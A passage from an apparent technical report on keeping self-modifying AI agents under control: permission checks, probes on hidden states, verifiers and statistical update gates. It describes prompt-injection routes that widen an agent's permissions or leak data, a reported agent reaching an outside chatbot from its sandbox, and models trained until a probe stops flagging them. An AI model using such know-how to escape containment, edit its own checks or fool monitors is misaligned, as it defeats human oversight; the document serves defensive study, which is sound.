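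Even under this rule, an agent could leak a secret by copying the text of a marked file into a new, unmarked file and sending that one. The marks therefore have to follow the data, as CaMeL's labels do while the data stays inside the interpreter.

"Do not mislead the user" can't be written as a rule of this kind. Suppose an assistant tells a customer, "Your refund has gone through." Whether this is misleading depends on the bank's records and on what the customer already believes, and the customer's beliefs are not among the steps a monitor can observe. An assistant can also mislead by leaving something out, so there may be no step to forbid. The second condition also fails, because a sentence that gives the wrong impression may be harmless once the next sentence corrects it.

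A designer can instead enforce a narrower rule, for example that any account balance in a message must match the figure the bank returned. This prevents only one of many kinds of false statement. The designer could also use a second language model to judge every message, but that model is itself a learned component, far too large to verify in the way Anderson required.

### Checking the whole plan in advance

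Schneider's result doesn't apply to tools that analyse a program before it runs. CaMeL's planning model writes the whole plan before the first tool call, and CaMeLoT takes advantage of this. It converts the plan into a finite-state machine, a map of all the paths that the plan could take, and a program called a model checker tests the rules on every path. It can therefore check liveness properties too. For example, a company's security team might require that an agent never leave an incident ticket open:

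Always(*ticket open* ⇒ Eventually(*ticket closed*))

If a path violates the rule, the model checker returns that path, and the planning model uses it to rewrite the plan. Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven rules for a security team, each with one deliberately faulty plan. CaMeLoT rejected all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. This difference was expected because the researchers chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express.

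The check covers only the plan. Even if the plan includes a step that closes the ticket, the tool may fail when the interpreter calls it, or CaMeL's own checks, which still run during execution, may block the step.

CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request. A language model chooses from a fixed set of rule types, and ordinary code translates its choices into logic. Across the 97 AgentDojo tasks, the model identified exactly the required actions in 85, and in three more once conditions in the request were taken into account. In the other nine, the model checker would have enforced the wrong requirements.

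### Permissions that the agent can edit

Schneider's monitors work only if the program can't write to the monitor's rules or memory. An agent that can edit its own settings files, as OpenClaw can, breaks this condition.

The payment checker lost its closure in behaviour this way, through the supplier list. An outsider can use the same weakness to remove a check entirely. Suppose a coding agent must ask its owner before running any command not on an approved list, and the list is in a project folder the agent may edit. If the agent downloads code containing a comment that tells it to add all commands to the list, and it obeys, it can then run anything without asking.

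Anderson described an early form of this problem in the Burroughs 6700 computer. It used records called descriptors to control what programs could access, but left some descriptors within reach of users' programs. This made it very difficult to be sure that no malicious programmer had altered them.

One solution is to require permission to change permissions. In Schneider's example of an access-control policy, users can grant rights to a file only if they have a separate control right over it. A coding agent without a control right over its settings could not add to its own list of permissions. The same policy gives control rights to whoever creates a file. That is sensible for people sharing a computer, but it would let an agent that writes its own tools decide who may use them. A designer might therefore want to reserve control rights over those tools for the owner.

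### Routes around the check

The monitor also has to observe every relevant step. A rule against sending messages covers only the ways of sending that its author lists, and Schneider warned that other ways may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

CaMeL's protection depends on keeping untrusted text away from an agent's planning model, but connecting several agents can let that text reach it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes an attacker who hides an instruction in a database. Another agent reads the database and passes the text to an email agent, whose planning model reads the instruction directly, changes its plan and sends private information to the attacker. Agents that exchange messages must therefore also pass on the labels that mark text as untrusted.

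OpenAI disclosed a case from September 2026 in which an agent contacted a chatbot outside its restricted environment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the agent was working on a training task that involved searching for information. The environment's service for looking up website addresses had a faulty setting, and the agent sent questions to the chatbot through that service.

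A monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began examining it three minutes later, but the job kept running until two and a half hours after the behaviour began. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

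### OpenAI's isolation and halt system

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's current safeguards as a combination of isolation, monitoring, training the model to behave as intended, and blocking dangerous requests or actions. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think training alone can yet be trusted to prevent harm.

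As 日本時事新聞 explains, the isolation has three layers. A sandbox limits what the model may access, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out, which may reveal escape routes the designers overlooked.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a separate system that stops models from producing output. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how it works. When monitoring finds a serious problem, it sends the job's ID to the Control Room system. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions.

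This design meets Anderson's second requirement well. A job can't get any output without going through the software that runs the model, so the halt works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. Like Ouroboros's supervisor, the halt doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. If Control Room fails, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software running the model refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers.

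The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order to stop. In the September incident, most of the delay came after the monitoring system raised the alarm. Halting a model also doesn't undo what it has already done, or necessarily end a program it started elsewhere. Control Room can limit the damage from a forbidden connection, but the network boundary has to prevent the connection.

OpenAI loosens this isolation once employees start using a model for ordinary work. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, which it needs to be useful. OpenAI then relies more on the model's training, on classifiers that detect dangerous use, and on monitoring what the model does.

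## Fixed monitors that read a changing model

A permission check reads tool calls, whose fields the designers defined. The field for a payment's recipient still means the same thing after a developer retrains the model. But many kinds of harm don't appear in these fields, so developers also build monitors that read a network's hidden states or rely on its labels for objects. The numbers in a hidden state get their meaning from training rather than a written specification, and more training can change that meaning. A monitor that reads them can therefore stay closed, in the sense that nobody edits it, while the description of its inputs goes out of date.

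### Scores and thresholds

The simplest monitor of this kind is a linear probe. A researcher runs the model on a few hundred prompts labelled harmful or harmless and records the hidden state *h* at one layer for each. She then fits weights *w* and an offset *b* so that the score

*z* = *w* · *h* + *b*

is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. In use, the probe flags any prompt that scores above a threshold, usually zero.

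AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) and accuracy are two common measures of how well a probe works. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It depends only on the order of the scores, and guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy is the share of prompts on the correct side of the threshold, so it also depends on where the scores lie relative to the threshold.

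Suppose a probe scores four harmless and four harmful prompts, and retraining then lowers every score by 5:

| | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | AUROC | Accuracy at threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −3, −2, −1, 1 | 0.5, 2, 3, 4 | 15/16 | 7/8 |
| After | −8, −7, −6, −4 | −4.5, −3, −2, −1 | 15/16 | 4/8 |

The probe correctly ranks 15 of the 16 pairings of a harmful prompt with a harmless one, both before and after the model is retrained. But after retraining it flags nothing, so it is right only about the harmless prompts. Moving the threshold to −5 would bring its accuracy back to 7/8.

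Training can easily cause such a shift. If it adds the same vector *d* to every hidden state *h*, the new score is *w* · (*h* + *d*) + *b*, so every score changes by *w* · *d*. If *d* is perpendicular to *w*, the scores don't change.

### A frozen probe in six retrained models

Lee and colleagues also tested frozen probes in their layer-freezing study. They fitted probes at four depths in each of six safety-trained models, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned each model on 100 harmful examples, in three runs, and applied the original probes to the fine-tuned models. This gave 72 combinations of model, depth and run.

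AUROC stayed between 0.750 and 0.995, but accuracy at the original threshold was 0.60 or lower in 49 of the 72 combinations. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have scored 0.50. Accuracy was generally lower where the scores had shifted more. An operator who checked only AUROC would have concluded that most of these monitors still worked.

Even a good ranking is weak evidence that a model is safe, since the six retrained models had almost stopped refusing harmful requests. Three of the models have base versions that never had safety training, and new probes fitted to those base versions separated the prompts nearly as well. The probes apparently detect what a request is about, which a model can represent whether or not it refuses.

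Lee and colleagues then tried to repair the probes for four of the models by moving only the threshold. They set it so that 5% of 100 harmless prompts, which are easy for an operator to collect, scored above it. On the 200 harmful prompts and the other 100 harmless ones, accuracy ranged from 0.45 to 0.97. A monitor that never raised an alarm would score 0.33. Accuracy varied greatly by layer. In OLMo-2-7B, an open model, it was 0.96 to 0.97 at layer 9 but 0.63 to 0.70 at layer 24.

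In a repeat of the test on Llama-3.1-8B, with prompts that the probe had never seen, recalibration raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts) from 0.602 to 0.713. But after fine-tuning on harmless data, recalibration made the probe worse at every depth, by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points. Recalibrating automatically after each update may therefore damage a working monitor.

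A recalibrated probe isn't closed in text, because one of its numbers changes with the model. The change is meant to keep its behaviour closed, so that a given prompt gets the same verdict as before, but in these experiments it only partly succeeded. Recalibrating on harmless prompts also controls only the rate of false alarms, which was 4% to 9% on the new prompts. It doesn't limit how many harmful prompts the probe misses, because the calculation uses no harmful prompts.

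The calibration prompts also need protection. Suppose an operator takes 100 of them from an agent's ordinary traffic, and the ten with the highest scores are harmful. A 5% target then puts the threshold among the harmful prompts' scores, and the probe misses every harmful prompt below it. A designer can prevent this by fixing the prompts, the target and the occasions for recalibration in advance. The procedure is then closed, but the threshold can still change as the model does.

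### Probes on ordinary successors

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studied milder, more ordinary changes than training on harmful examples. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek had made by training the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with its reasoning model R1. The test prompts included pairs such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", so that alarming words alone would not reveal which prompts were harmful.

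The probes had an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models, and applying them to a successor changed this by −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from OR-Bench, a separate benchmark, the change was −0.015 to +0.053. Yet the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°. Only movement along *w* changes a probe's output, so part of the rotation may not have affected the probe. In the distilled models, directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, so a large angle is weak evidence that a probe has failed.

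The threshold held up less well. With the threshold set at zero, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. A threshold can fail even when the model stays the same. One that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the training benchmark caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. An operator may therefore be able to keep a probe's weights within a model family, but should check its threshold for each new model and each new kind of traffic.

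Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) reached a much bleaker conclusion in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained toxicity classifiers on embeddings, the vectors with which a model represents whole texts, and then added noise to the embeddings to imitate a model update. At a noise level of 0.02, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance level. The classifiers were more than 80% confident in 72% of their errors, so average confidence would have given operators little warning.

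The disturbance may have been much larger than the rotation of about 1° that Sahoo and colleagues describe. Their formula for random noise adds noise of size 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates, for a total of about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, which rotates a vector of length 1 by about 31°. They also report a collapse after adding one fixed vector to every embedding. This is hard to explain, because it would shift all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and barely change AUROC. Sahoo and colleagues caution that real updates may behave differently. Tsatsos used real successor models, so his results are better evidence about updates within a model family.

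Tsatsos cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who used probes to look for hidden misbehaviour in deliberately corrupted models. The probes carried over between models trained from the same base, but not between models with different bases. An operator who switches an agent to another company's model will therefore probably need new probes.

### Training against a monitor

A monitor is more likely to become unreliable when developers use its verdicts to train the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments on two models that comply with harmful requests, one because researchers had removed its refusals and the other because its developer had never added any. At each step the model wrote answers, a probe scored its hidden states, and training changed the model to lower the scores.

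When the probe stayed frozen, its training loss fell to zero, meaning that it no longer flagged anything, but the models' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had moved the hidden states across the probe's boundary without changing the models' behaviour enough. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, using the same 1,500 labelled answers, harmfulness fell substantially. The models still seldom refused openly. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other answers were disrupted text.

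New probes fitted after training with updated probes had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, close to the 0.88 and 0.89 measured on the original models. The models still encoded this information, but reading it required refitting a probe, so this design keeps the labelled examples fixed rather than the probe.

Monitors that read outputs instead of hidden states can go out of date too. Words and pictures keep their meaning when a model changes, but the model may start to produce outputs unlike those developers tested the monitor on. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) reports this for image generators trained on a frozen judge's scores. The judge agreed less with an outside panel as training moved the generator further from its starting point. The researchers then updated the judge over five rounds, using new images that the judge itself had labelled. Agreement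 recovered briefly each time, but the peak rank correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.19.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, explains why a single correction doesn't last. Training pushes the robot's behaviour towards cases that the verifier wrongly scores highly, and after a correction the next round of training pushes it towards other such cases. The survey suggests a test that developers could run at every checkpoint. They would show the attempts that the training verifier passed to a panel of verifiers not used in training, and report the fraction that the panel rejects.

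### A verifier that was wrong 91% of the time

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a review by Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), mentions a robot agent whose saved verifier was wrong on 91% of the later attempts it passed. The case comes from *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which language-model agents wrote control programs for simulated robots and kept what worked. In one type of experiment, the agents had no outside judge and had to build their own success checks.

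In its first session, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 wrote a check for whether the robot had placed an object correctly. It calibrated the check on 16 attempts, only three of which were failures. Nothing had moved in those three, so the agent had no example of a robot moving an object to the wrong place. The check later passed 699 attempts, 91% of them failures. A pass also stopped the robot, so 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. The agent had stored the check's verdict in memory as a fact, and it carried over to every later session.

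This run solved 4.6% of its tasks, and two runs with the same set-up but without the faulty check solved 15.5% and 23.6%. The check probably explains much of the gap, but chance may have contributed, since Wang and colleagues also report a 20.9-point difference between two runs of another model with identical set-ups.

This check was never sound, and keeping it fixed preserved the original mistake, though the case is sometimes useful as a warning about outdated monitors. A check that starts out sound can also become inadequate as a robot improves. Luo and colleagues give the example of a detector that counts a grasp as successful if the object leaves the table. This works well enough while the robot mostly misses. Once the robot lifts objects reliably, it may crush some of them, and the detector will count those grasps as successes.

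Luo and colleagues recommend updating the judge while keeping the task the same. Adding a force sensor to detect crushing serves the original aim of lifting objects undamaged, whereas rewarding speed despite damage would change that aim. *FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot-learning system that takes a similar approach. It freezes the learned evaluator while the robot's controller trains, then updates the evaluator on new attempts. It verifies the final success of each attempt separately. Updating the evaluator helped, but the experiments used only one training run per condition.

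Stored judgements can also include the model version they apply to. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026), a planning program keeps notes on what the robot's learned controller does badly. When the controller changes, the system marks any advice to avoid using the controller as unverified, so the planner can test that advice again. Otherwise, the planner might keep avoiding the new controller even if it had learned to grasp.

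### When labels and world models change

Sculley and colleagues at Google called the wider problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). In *Beyond Monolithic Models*, Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026) explain that training fits all parts of a learned system together, so changing one part alters the inputs to later parts, which may no longer handle them correctly. Sculley and colleagues had also warned that manually set thresholds can become invalid when the model updates.

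A rule that uses a network's labels has the same weakness. Suppose a delivery robot must stay two metres away from anything its vision model labels "person", and the model gives cyclists that label. The developer then installs a better model that labels them "cyclist" instead. The rule's code is unchanged and runs correctly, but the robot may now pass within half a metre of a cyclist.

The developer can repair this rule by adding the new label. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered harder cases, in which an agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world and the agent then replaces that model. The goal becomes undefined if nothing in the new model clearly corresponds to what it referred to. He proposed looking for a mapping between the two models' states that preserves the effects of the agent's actions as far as possible, then using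 it to translate the goal.

Such a mapping preserves predictions, but it may not preserve what the designer cared about. If the robot's old model never predicted a difference between a person standing still and a shop mannequin, the mapping provides no basis for telling them apart. Someone who knows why the rule exists would have to supply the distinction.

### Inputs with a fixed meaning

Designers can instead limit what a monitor reads. Schuler and colleagues propose "symbolic seams", fixed checkpoints between learned components. Each seam has defined input and output types, checks the data against a numbered version of the rules, and records the result. A seam for the delivery robot might accept only the labels "person", "vehicle" and "other". If a new model produced the label "cyclist", the seam would reject it, and the developers would have to decide how the rule should treat cyclists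 before using the model.

However, a new model might label cyclists as "vehicle". The type would be valid, so the seam would let the label through. Schuler and colleagues therefore want seams to check statistical properties too, such as how well a component's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The robot's developers would also need a fixed set of labelled pictures of cyclists. Schuler and colleagues acknowledge that a seam makes it possible to check the declared interface but doesn't guarantee the reasoning that follows. Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiments.

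A monitor can also have its own sensors. The robot could measure distances with a laser scanner and keep two metres from every obstacle, however the vision model classifies it. Retraining the vision model wouldn't change what the scanner's readings mean. But the robot would give lamp posts as much room as people, which may make some pavements impassable.

Relying on a sensor introduces further assumptions. Many of the control programs in Wang and colleagues' experiments calculated object positions from a camera image, on the assumption that the camera stayed in place. When the researchers moved it, the programs' success rate fell to 9%, compared with 90% under seven other hardware faults. A learned controller still succeeded 69% of the time with the camera moved. Designers also have to choose a sensor that can detect the failure in question. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*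 (2026) examines only attempts that a robot had reported as successful and compares how well joint sensors and cameras can reveal the false reports.

The most direct approach is to check what happened in the world. In *CoEvolve* (2026), a system for humanoid robots, a learned evaluator helps interpret the scene and diagnose failures, but the system accepts or rejects each step based on measured quantities such as the stability of the load. Wang and colleagues graded their agents' finished programs with a separate judge that had access to the simulator's true state. The agents couldn't change this judge, though some read information they weren't supposed to have, such as object shapes in the simulator's files.

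Outcome checks can also be wrong from the start. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) repaired the success checkers of three robot benchmarks and reapplied them to the same recorded attempts. Verdicts changed on all three, mostly in a few tasks. An error like this is easier to fix than a drifting probe, because retraining the robot doesn't change what the checker measures, and one repair can correct old results as well as new ones.

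A monitor can check some effects of software agents in the same way. A company can compare its agent's reports with the bank's record of payments, which means the same thing whatever model the agent uses. This comparison happens after the money has left, so it can't replace a check before payment. Many other harms, such as misleading answers, leave no such record, so a person or another learned model has to judge the conversation.

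## Fixed tests that admit or reject self-modifications

Monitors watch a system that has already changed, but a designer can also add an update gate, a fixed test that accepts or rejects each proposed change before it takes effect. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a simple gate that admits a new agent to its archive only if the agent can still edit code, and Ouroboros has several language models review its commits. Neither guarantees anything about the changes it accepts. Some researchers have designed gates that do, at first with mathematical proofs and more recently with statistics.

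### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher, which looks for rewrites together with proofs about them. A utility function *u* defines the goal, typically the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's life. A rewrite goes ahead only when the searcher has proved a statement of this form:

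*u*(switch to the new program now) > *u*(keep running the current program)

The right-hand side includes everything the current program might achieve by searching longer. If the axioms are consistent, a proof therefore shows that the rewrite is better than continuing to search for another.

The initial axioms describe:

- how the hardware changes its state from one step to the next
- which rewards and costs follow from inputs, outputs and computing time
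- what the designer knows about the environment
- the rules of arithmetic and probability
- the initial contents of memory, including the program's own code
- the utility function

The searcher can add a line to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording the observed contents of its memory, so it can't add a false step. One instruction, *check*, tests whether the last line has the required form. Initially, it is the only instruction that can launch a rewrite.

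The machine may also rewrite its proof searcher, and even its axioms or utility function if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the old utility function. The only thing it cannot change is data that the hardware controls, such as the clock. Schmidhuber considers this openness an advantage because a fixed proof searcher would keep its inefficiencies forever. But it also means that the gate's authority is fixed only until the first accepted rewrite. After that, the machine keeps only the safeguards that the new program contains.

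A safety check gets no special protection in this design. If the check takes time and *u* doesn't include the value of what it prevents, the machine may be able to prove that deleting the check raises *u*. Schmidhuber describes a related case in which the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible, and the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. A designer who wants to keep a check must either write its purpose into *u* or put the check where the machine can't rewrite it. The proofs also hold only for the world that the axioms describe. The Simplex guarantee for a car had the same kind of limit and failed on a wet road.

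### Rice's theorem

Even a gate that nobody can rewrite can't judge every program correctly. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A behavioural property depends on what a program does, not on how its code is written.

No gate can always determine whether a program will ever email the customer database to a stranger. For any program *P*, one can build a larger program that runs *P* without network access and then, if *P* finishes, emails the database to a stranger. The larger program sends the email if and only if *P* finishes, so a gate that could always predict the email could also determine whether any program eventually finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

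A gate can still be sound, meaning that it never accepts a program that has the forbidden behaviour. For example, it might search for a proof of safety for an hour and accept the change only if it finds one. Such a gate also rejects some harmless changes. Designers can reduce the number of harmless changes rejected by requiring whoever proposes a change to supply the proof, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. They can also restrict the language in which changes are written, so that safe programs are easy to recognise.

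Schmidhuber considers Rice's theorem largely irrelevant to real machines, because the theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs and a real machine handles a limited number of events. If a program must stop within a million steps, a gate can run it on a given input and observe the result. But a program that reads only 100 bits has 2<sup>100</sup> possible inputs, far too many to try. For large programs, the analysis usually requires too much computation well before undecidability matters.

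### A gate that accepts only extensions

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) built a proof-checking gate for a tower of interpreters like the one in 3-Lisp, where programs can change the rules that run them. A proposed change can come from any source, including a language model, but it must come with a proof. The kernel of the proof language Lean, a small trusted program, checks the proof before the change takes effect.

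The proof must show that the change is a conservative extension, meaning that existing computations keep their results. One proposal let programs use a number as a function, which is ordinarily an error. Under the new rule, (2 3 4) multiplies the numbers and gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate accepted this change. It refused another proposal, which would have doubled every numerical result, because no proof could show that existing results stayed the same.

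This gate enforces the distinction between extension and redefinition, whereas the CLOS protocol's rules depended on programmers to follow them. It doesn't show that the added behaviour is safe. For example, if a payment program relied on that error to stop a malformed payment, the new rule could let the payment continue.

The gate can also change, but only if a gate one level up approves the change. Amin leaves open which guarantees still hold when such approvals build on one another.

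### The Löbian obstacle

A system that uses proofs to approve its own successor faces a further problem. Suppose a parent program takes an action only if a proof system *T* proves that the action is safe. It wants to replace itself with a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same *T*. The parent can't foresee every action the successor will consider, so it needs a general argument. For any action *a*, it would like to prove:

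If *T* proves that *a* is safe, then *a* is safe.

By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove "if *T* proves that *a* is safe, then *a* is safe" for a particular action *a* only if it can already prove that *a* is safe. The parent would have to establish the safety of each future action itself, which removes the benefit of having a successor that can work out more than the parent can.

The theorem is less strange when the claim is a falsehood such as 0 = 1. "If *T* proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" then means that *T* never proves 0 = 1, and so is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

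A system can approve a successor that is weaker than itself. For example, a parent that uses *T* plus an axiom stating that whatever *T* proves is true can approve a successor that uses *T* alone. That successor can then approve only something weaker still, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows in a formal model that simple approaches fail in one of two ways. Under some, an agent can't justify even obviously safe rewrites, which is the Löbian obstacle. Others permit too much and lead to the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off an important task forever because each day it concludes that its successor will do it, and every successor reasons the same way.

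The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine. To approve a slightly different proof searcher, the machine must show that any rewrites the new searcher later proves useful really are useful. Schmidhuber argues that one proof covers all later self-changes, because the utility comparison takes them into account. Such a proof would cover them if the machine found one, but Löb's theorem blocks the most natural way of finding it.

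Limiting the length of proofs doesn't automatically remove the difficulty, since *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed. The difficulty may not arise for agents that reason probabilistically, an observation that *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits to Stuart Armstrong. The paper also sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time.

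A gate that never changes avoids the problem more simply, because it never has to approve its own successor. It can check each proposed modification from scratch, whatever the system behind it has become. This is a good argument for keeping the gate fixed even if everything else can change.

### Error budgets

Proofs about large neural networks are rarely available, so *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The system proposes a candidate, such as a model after further training, and freezes it. The test then compares the candidate with the current version on newly drawn cases, and the system adopts the candidate only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough.

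An ordinary test at the 5% level has at most a 5% chance of accepting a candidate that is no better than the current version. These errors accumulate over many tests. If a system proposes 100 useless changes and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 99.4%.

Wu and colleagues therefore fix a total error budget δ for the system's whole life and give test number *n* a share α<sub>*n*</sub> of it. The chance of ever accepting a non-improving change can't exceed the sum of the shares. One of their schedules is

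α<sub>*n*</sub> = 6δ / (π²*n*²)

The shares add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. With a budget of 5%, the first test gets about 3.0%, the second 0.76%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%. The system can propose changes indefinitely without exceeding the budget.

The bound holds even when later proposals depend on earlier results, as long as each test is valid given everything that happened before it. The gate must therefore draw its test cases after the candidate is frozen. It must also count failed and interrupted tests, and a restart must not reset the count. The evaluator, access to the test data, the test code and the record of how much of the error budget has been used form a protected layer that no candidate may change. The guarantee assumes that this layer works correctly and doesn't cover changes to it.

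Stricter tests need more data. For scores between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues give a number of test cases that is enough to accept a true improvement of size μ with probability 1 − β:

*n*<sub>cases</sub> > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Suppose a change raises the average score by 0.01 and the designer wants a 90% chance of accepting it. With the schedule above, about 229,000 cases are enough for the first test, 381,000 for the tenth and 516,000 for the hundredth, and the number keeps rising slowly with every later test. More efficient tests may need fewer cases.

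If the amount of data stays fixed, the gate misses more and more improvements. In one calculation by Wu and colleagues, each observation was +1 or −1 and a true improvement averaged 0.10. With at most 512 observations, their test accepted the improvement 28.7% of the time at the 5% level. At the stricter level that a similar schedule assigns to the tenth test, it accepted the improvement 4.6% of the time, and the best possible test would have accepted it 14.6% of the time.

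They also ran the gate on a real image classifier. The first candidate, trained further at a lower learning rate, was right where the current model was wrong in 3,941 of 25,000 comparisons, and the reverse happened in 954, so the gate adopted it. For the next candidate, trained from the adopted model, the counts were 401 and 405, so the gate rejected it. The run shows that the procedure works in practice, but two decisions are too few to show whether the long-run error rate is correct.

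Simulations only partly support the error budget. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds in which a system chose settings for numerical integration. When the system adopted changes after a brief screening, 76.5% of runs included at least one non-improving change. With the error budget, none did. But an ordinary 5% test for each candidate also made no errors and needed less data, so the benefit here came from careful testing, not the budget. In another set of simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with an error from 3–4% to at most 0.2%, but it also blocked useful changes. When improvements were small, the system accepted 0.32 of them per run instead of 1.30.

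### Better on a measure, but not necessarily safe

This budget controls the error of accepting a change that doesn't improve a chosen score. Such a change may be harmless. In the second set of simulations, almost all the errors the budget prevented involved changes that had no effect.

A change that improves the score can still be dangerous. The coding agent SE-Agent, for example, solved more software problems after gathering experience but refused far fewer requests for malicious code. A gate that measured only solved problems could have accepted this change on strong statistical evidence.

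The gate therefore needs a separate test for safety. A designer might let the refusal rate fall by at most one percentage point. If the gate compares each candidate with the version before it, fifty accepted changes could lower the rate by fifty points. Wu and colleagues cite work on medical software by Feng and colleagues, who studied this gradual deterioration under the name "bio-creep". Comparing every candidate with a fixed minimum, such as a refusal rate of 98%, prevents this deterioration.

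Averages can hide the same kind of loss within a single update. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, analyse agents that edit their own harness to fix failed tasks and may damage tasks that used to work. Let *Z* be the current failure rate, *L* the contribution of the failed tasks to the change in average reward, and *d* the largest average change that the gate allows on the other tasks. If the gate could measure these exactly, then

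gain in average reward ≥ *L* − (1 − *Z*)*d*

Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks, and a new harness raises the average reward on those tasks by 0.3. Then *L* is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If *d* is 0.05, losses on the other tasks can lower the overall average reward by at most 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the overall average rises by at least 0.02. Cai and colleagues' gate also subtracts allowances for measurement error and accepts a change only if the remaining gain is positive.

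Suppose that 1% of the agent's tasks are harmful requests, for which a refusal earns the full reward. If the new harness makes the agent comply with all of them, the average over the previously successful tasks falls by only about 0.01. The limit is 0.05, so the gate can accept a harness that removes every refusal. To prevent this, the designer must test harmful requests separately.

With the same *d* and *Z* and no measurement error, the rule also rejects every change once the agent's average reward reaches 0.96, because repairing failures can no longer outweigh the assumed worst-case loss of 0.04. Cai and colleagues propose measuring each candidate's actual losses instead, which permits further improvement but requires more evidence.

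It isn't always clear what counts as one change. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) points out that a single accepted update may alter several components of a harness, so a safety analysis has to separate the individual changes that persist. A log that records only "update accepted" lacks the detail for this.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a complete coding agent with a built-in error budget. The language model stays frozen, and the gate controls changes to a small adapter and to the harness. On 52 software problems, the added machinery raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. The gains and the test are both small, and the test measures coding ability rather than safety. Wu and colleagues note that the whole combination has not been proved safe.

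### A ceiling on useful acceptances

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can let a system improve forever at a limited total risk. At step *n*, let δ<sub>*n*</sub> be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe proposal, and let TPR<sub>*n*</sub> (the true positive rate) be the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires two things:

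δ<sub>1</sub> + δ<sub>2</sub> + δ<sub>3</sub> + … is finite

TPR<sub>1</sub> + TPR<sub>2</sub> + TPR<sub>3</sub> + … is infinite

A gate that rejects every modification meets the first requirement but fails the second. A gate that accepts a constant share of unsafe modifications fails the first.

Suppose the gate computes a score for each proposal and accepts those above a threshold. The scores of safe and unsafe proposals both follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the safe average is *s* standard deviations higher. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the best possible gate with error rate δ accepts safe proposals at the rate

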